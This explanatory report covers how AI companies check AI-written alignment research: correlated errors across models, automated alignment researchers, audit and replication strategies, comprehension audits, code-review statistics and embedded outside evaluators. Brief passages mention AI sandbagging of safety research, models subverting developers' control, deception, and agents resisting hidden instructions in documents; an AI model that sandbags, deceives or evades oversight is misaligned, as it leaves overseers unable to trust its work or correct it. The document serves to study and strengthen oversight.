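*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83 (0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values), and errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than between them. On three of four data sets, averaging the estimates of 14 or 15 models reduced bias by at most 4%. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced it by about three quarters.

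Two models may fail the same question because they share a flaw or because the question is hard, and these causes are difficult to separate. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated correlation between models depends on how researchers account for question difficulty and which models they compare. When the comparison included only OpenAI's models, they didn't appear correlated, because the analysis attributed their common mistakes to difficult questions. Adding more varied models raised the estimate. A company that compares only its own agents could therefore miss a flaw they all share.

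None of these experiments measured errors in research projects. Studies of different questions may have less in common than answers to the same question, so the 0.5 in the example is only an illustration.

### Why separate audits miss the problem

An audit checks whether one study is sound, not whether errors are correlated across studies. Suppose each release decision relies on ten studies, and each study has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If the errors are independent, six or more studies will be wrong in about one release in 6,800. If a single shared assumption causes all the errors, all ten will be wrong in one release in ten. A perfect auditor who records only the share of studies that are wrong would find an average of 10% in both cases.

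Random sampling makes a shared cause even harder to notice. If the ten studies are among the month's 1,000 outputs and the company audits 20, the chance that the sample includes at least two of them is about 1.6%. Even an auditor who reviews all ten may pass them if they rest on an assumption that everyone in the field accepts.

Online training can improve individual studies substantially while barely improving the final judgement. Suppose that judgement rests on the average of ten studies, and that half of the variance in each study's error comes from a flaw they all share and half from mistakes of its own. If training halves the variance from the individual mistakes, the total variance of each study's error falls by 25%. But the variance of the average falls by only 4.5%, because averaging had already removed most of the individual mistakes. The correlation between the studies' errors rises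 from 0.5 to 0.67.

A company that knows this can reduce the risk of overconfidence by giving its agents' studies less weight, but it still has to decide how much less. Ten studies are worth 2.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.4 at 0.7, and audits of single studies don't show which figure is closer to the truth. If the company discounts the studies too heavily, it loses much of what its agents have learned.

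### Research that people evaluate fairly well

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measure has improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, no experiment or proof can settle the matter, so they mostly have to think and argue.

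Carlsmith counts experimental alignment research as normal science, where people have a fairly good record of reaching agreement and making progress. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and can repeat experiments at the speed of computers. If a result seems wrong, they can often test another prediction. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluating AI research in other sciences, and their methods could help with alignment.

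But Carlsmith counts the safety assessment itself as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He also notes that a company can repeat a failed training run, but may not get a second try after relying on a flawed safety case. So he agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the final judgement is difficult. They differ more about how far experiments can help with it.

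Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could greatly improve methods for evaluating conceptual work. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he suggests tests on recent research that the AI system hasn't seen, such as new results in string theory. Such tests are harder to construct for a safety assessment, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### Fixes that a benchmark can judge

Some alignment problems have a metric for success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) studied automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of a model. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, invented claims, revealing private information and telling users what they want to hear. They used Claude Opus 4.8, and in the main experiments they trained models with about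 2 to 7 billion weights.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five separate researcher agents then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A monitor checked their code against these rules and against the written description.

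A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.7 closes 40% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 27%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

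For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations, an AI judge rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The rating for following instructions hidden in documents and other data fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but deception improved less, from 7.5 to 5.7.

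The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures that the human ideas covered. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. But they couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In another experiment, giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

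The study also ran a test closer to aligning a successor, giving Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a combined audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results support Carlsmith's optimism where a benchmark measures the right thing, but one benchmark was not enough when agents worked on resisting hidden instructions. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they targeted. On two benchmarks it hadn't trained for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. A hundred studies that used only the first benchmark could all find real gains and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the model had become safer.

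Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to work without such measures, and that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. Their checks were also not fully independent, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and conducted and judged the simulated conversations. A blind spot common to Claude models could therefore have affected every stage.

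### Using different models and methods

The formula for the effective number of studies suggests that using different kinds of studies helps more than adding similar ones. Three studies with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5 independent studies, which is more than any number of studies with a correlation of 0.5 can provide. A company could combine tests of behaviour, examination of a model's internals and experiments on models with known faults, so that no single mistake affects them all.

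Using different models helps somewhat. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, ten agents would be worth 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Picking models from different developers is a poor way to choose which ones to combine. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least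 alike. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote had almost no such effect. Choosing models whose writing shares less structure might therefore roughly halve the agreement above chance.

Agents may also drift back to the same methods. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the agents' proposals were at first as varied as if they were spread evenly over nearly four types of method. By the second half of the run, that number had fallen to about 1.3, so a company that wants variety may have to require it. In another test, an AI judge rejected proposals that weren't original enough. The best methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those found without the judge, but results in the simulated conversations were mixed.

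### Auditing the combined conclusion

An auditor can also examine the assessment as a whole by listing the assumptions behind each study and asking how many studies would still count if a given assumption were false. If seven of the ten rely on the same honesty test, the company knows to check that test first.

Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. These are diagrams in which arrows show what each claim depends on, with a probability for each link. A shared assumption appears once, with arrows to every study that depends on it, so the calculation counts its support only once. But the diagram contains only the assumptions that someone thought to include.

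Results can also show a pattern together even when each one passes its own check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the chosen methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases. Each drop passed the check for lost abilities, which could detect only losses of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more. If gains and losses had been equally likely, ten losses in a row would have happened about once in a thousand times. The tests reused the same 200 prompts, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests a real loss of ability.

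Audits of combined conclusions produce too few labels for online training. A company that releases four models a year has only four safety assessments to judge, and may never learn whether some of them were right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known. Such tests could provide many more examples, though an agent that does well on them might still misjudge a safety assessment.

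### Replicating the studies that carry most weight

A company can't replicate every study, but it can remove each one from the assessment in turn and see how much the estimated risk changes. The studies whose removal changes it most deserve an independent replication. The company should also remove groups of studies that share a flaw. If five studies share one, removing a single study may change very little because the other four still support the same conclusion.

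The replication should not rely on the assumption most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where half of each study's error variance came from a shared flaw, eliminating every mistake unique to a single study would reduce the variance of the combined estimate by only 9%. A second team using the same honesty test could achieve at most that reduction, while a team using a different test could also discover that the original test measured politeness rather than honesty.

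An agent could choose a few key studies for people to check, but then the company has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents instead write a small number of new studies that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent would try to predict the original studies' conclusions from the new ones, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People would then have much less to read. But if the original studies share a false conclusion, a good summary will preserve that too.

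### Waiting before an irreversible step

At eight hours each, thorough audits of ten studies would take up all 40 of the company's monthly audit hours for two months, and replications would take longer. If the company sets the release date first, the most important checks may still be unfinished when it has to decide.

The company can also divide the decision into smaller ones, for example by giving a few users limited access to the model before releasing it widely. If it can withdraw the model at every stage, an early mistake may do little harm and leave time to correct it. This doesn't help with harm that appears only after wide release, or with a model that people can copy and keep.

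Waiting is useful only if the company uses the time to look for evidence that could prove the assessment wrong. If its agents instead spend the two months writing 90 more studies with the same correlation of 0.5, the 100 studies will be equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, up from 1.8 for the original 10.

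## How AI companies check their own AI-written research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do, but much less about how people check that research. The figures don't show how much of the research is degraded.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic measures its research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. In a September 2026 post quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, the company reports that in August Claude "leads" 26% of the work and that over 90% is at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". A person can approve a report without reading the code behind it, so the 26% figure does not measure how well people check the work.

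OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that rate, a researcher who spent an hour a day checking agents would have to cover about 25 hours of agent work in that hour. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

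These figures come from the companies themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, made its own estimate between August and October 2026 using Anthropic's internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. The estimate is about speed, and Anthropic could be progressing faster on well-specified tasks while still getting many degraded results on fuzzy ones.

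### What the companies disclose about review

OpenAI reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a known outcome. This restriction excludes much of the research that auditors find hardest to judge.

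Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention doesn't show whether the researcher understood the agent's code. She may have found a subtle error, or she may have seen the program crash and told the agent to try again. A falling intervention rate could mean either that agents had improved or that people had stopped looking. *Research acceleration* doesn't report how many finished results people checked or how many they found to be wrong.

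Some staff say they no longer read much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who said staff now have to ask one copy of the model to read another's output. These two remarks can't show how common the practice is.

Anthropic has similar difficulties. Its *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, says Anthropic is at a stage where automated reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. In Anthropic's study of its own workplace, some staff worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude. Bodkin and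 colleagues cite randomised experiments that support this worry, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

A company could learn more by working backwards from known errors. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal to record how serious each defect was, how long it went unnoticed and how much human and automated review it had received. This would show how often reviewers miss errors that are later found. It would not capture errors that nobody finds, and the results would arrive late.

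### What the risk reports rest on

Anthropic's risk assessments list diffuse sandbagging of safety research as a possible route to harm, but there is little evidence about the quality of ordinary research. The company found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5, though this finding doesn't cover work that is poor for other reasons.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on automated research, covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed the section and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing and detail of its questions, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating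 it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make, repeated both criticisms. A survey also can't reveal errors that the staff never noticed.

METR had wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. This helps an evaluator judge what a model might do, but to estimate the share of degraded research, METR would also have needed a random sample of finished outputs and time to check them.

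### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding of AI-written work. Each audit examines a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusion. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

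Auditors pick a random share of contributions, along with others that are important or that nobody seems to have read closely. They study the design, code and results without telling the team. Then they call the team to an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.

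At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the research. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, code and process. For the findings and analysis, it needs only good familiarity and evidence of due care. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if no one in the field knows.

The auditors then give the team one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is adequate throughout, and gets a conditional pass with a deadline if it has a gap in something less critical. It fails if it doesn't understand something important. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected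 releases. A team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know.

The pause could prevent harm where retraining would come too late, by keeping a company from relying on a result. The examinations may also make researchers more careful in advance. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them and relied less on automation.

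No AI company has tried this yet. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would conduct at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's. Each audit would take about 45 auditor-hours, compared with eight for the thorough check in the running example, though one contribution may contain far more work than one report. If there were no failures, it would be unclear whether staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

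### A flawed analysis that passes

Bodkin and colleagues used an AI model to draft two invented cases that show what the grades measure. In one, a team has built software that trains models with many different settings and passes the best one to other teams. People have reviewed every code change, and the automated tests have passed. The team leader tells the auditors that the software excludes runs that stop early. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, so the team fails.

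In the other case, an engineer is preparing the test results for a new model. On the first run, one reasoning benchmark shows a six-point swing. She thinks of three possible causes, then reruns the tests with a new random seed on a different machine. This time the score is normal, and she reports only that one. When the auditors ask her to justify leaving out the first result, she admits that she can't.

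The auditors pass her team. She knows what she did and can follow their objection, so they treat the mistake as poor scientific judgement and recommend more rigour. But someone auditing the report itself would have good reason to mark it as degraded, because it omits an unexplained result, and a normal second run doesn't show that the first was wrong.

Conversely, if an agent compares two methods fairly and the responsible researcher approves the report without reading it, the output is sound but the researcher would fail the examination.

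A comprehension grade is therefore unsuitable as a training label. If engineers rewarded the agent whenever its team passed, they would reward work that people can explain, including the engineer's selective report. The auditors already have to read the code and results before the meeting, so they could record a separate verdict on the output with little extra work, and engineers could train the agent on that verdict.

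### Review activity in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues investigated whether people are paying less attention to code by studying 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code.

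A merged change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The researchers identified AI use from labels in the code's history, accounts belonging to agents and the names that some tools give their work. By the last quarter they found it in 17% of changes, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. They treated 42 accounts separately, each of which had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter.

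| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, March 2024 | Reviewed by a person, March 2026 | Comments per line, June 2026, compared with early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detected AI use | 78% | 79% | 46% |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 72% | 36% |
| High-volume accounts | 48% | 24% | Too few comments to compare reliably |

The share of ordinary changes that people review has hardly moved, but reviewers now write less than half as many comments per line. People seem to review AI-written changes somewhat less often, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors. The fall for high-volume accounts is also smaller, to about 40%, in repositories active throughout. The researchers defined those accounts by volume alone, so the accounts may not belong to people using AI.

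By the end of the same period, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Combined with the fall in comments per line, this suggests that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. The estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups, but it fits the explanation that reviewers have limited time better than the explanation that they have stopped caring.

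Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip, and people can discuss code elsewhere. AI probably wrote some of the changes in which no AI use was detected. AI companies may also review their private code differently. Even a careful code reviewer may not check whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

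### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public.

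OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators with narrower tasks.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage |
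| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The OpenAI projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review.

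Critics say this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

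In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Under the publication terms he quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

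None of the published remits includes checking a random sample of AI-written research for correctness. METR will sample records at OpenAI, but these cover a model's attempts during training and testing. They could help explain why a model learns to produce convincing but careless work. Transluce comes closest to auditing research, since it could discover that a test meant to measure honesty measures something else. But it will examine one group of tests, so its findings can't show how much of OpenAI's other research is degraded. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company's September commitment included testing whether staff understand the work.

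METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for random audits if both sides agreed to them. Six people working full-time could complete about 120 eight-hour checks a month, which is six times as many as in the running example, and each would be far more thorough. But the team would then have no time for the risk assessments it is there to do.
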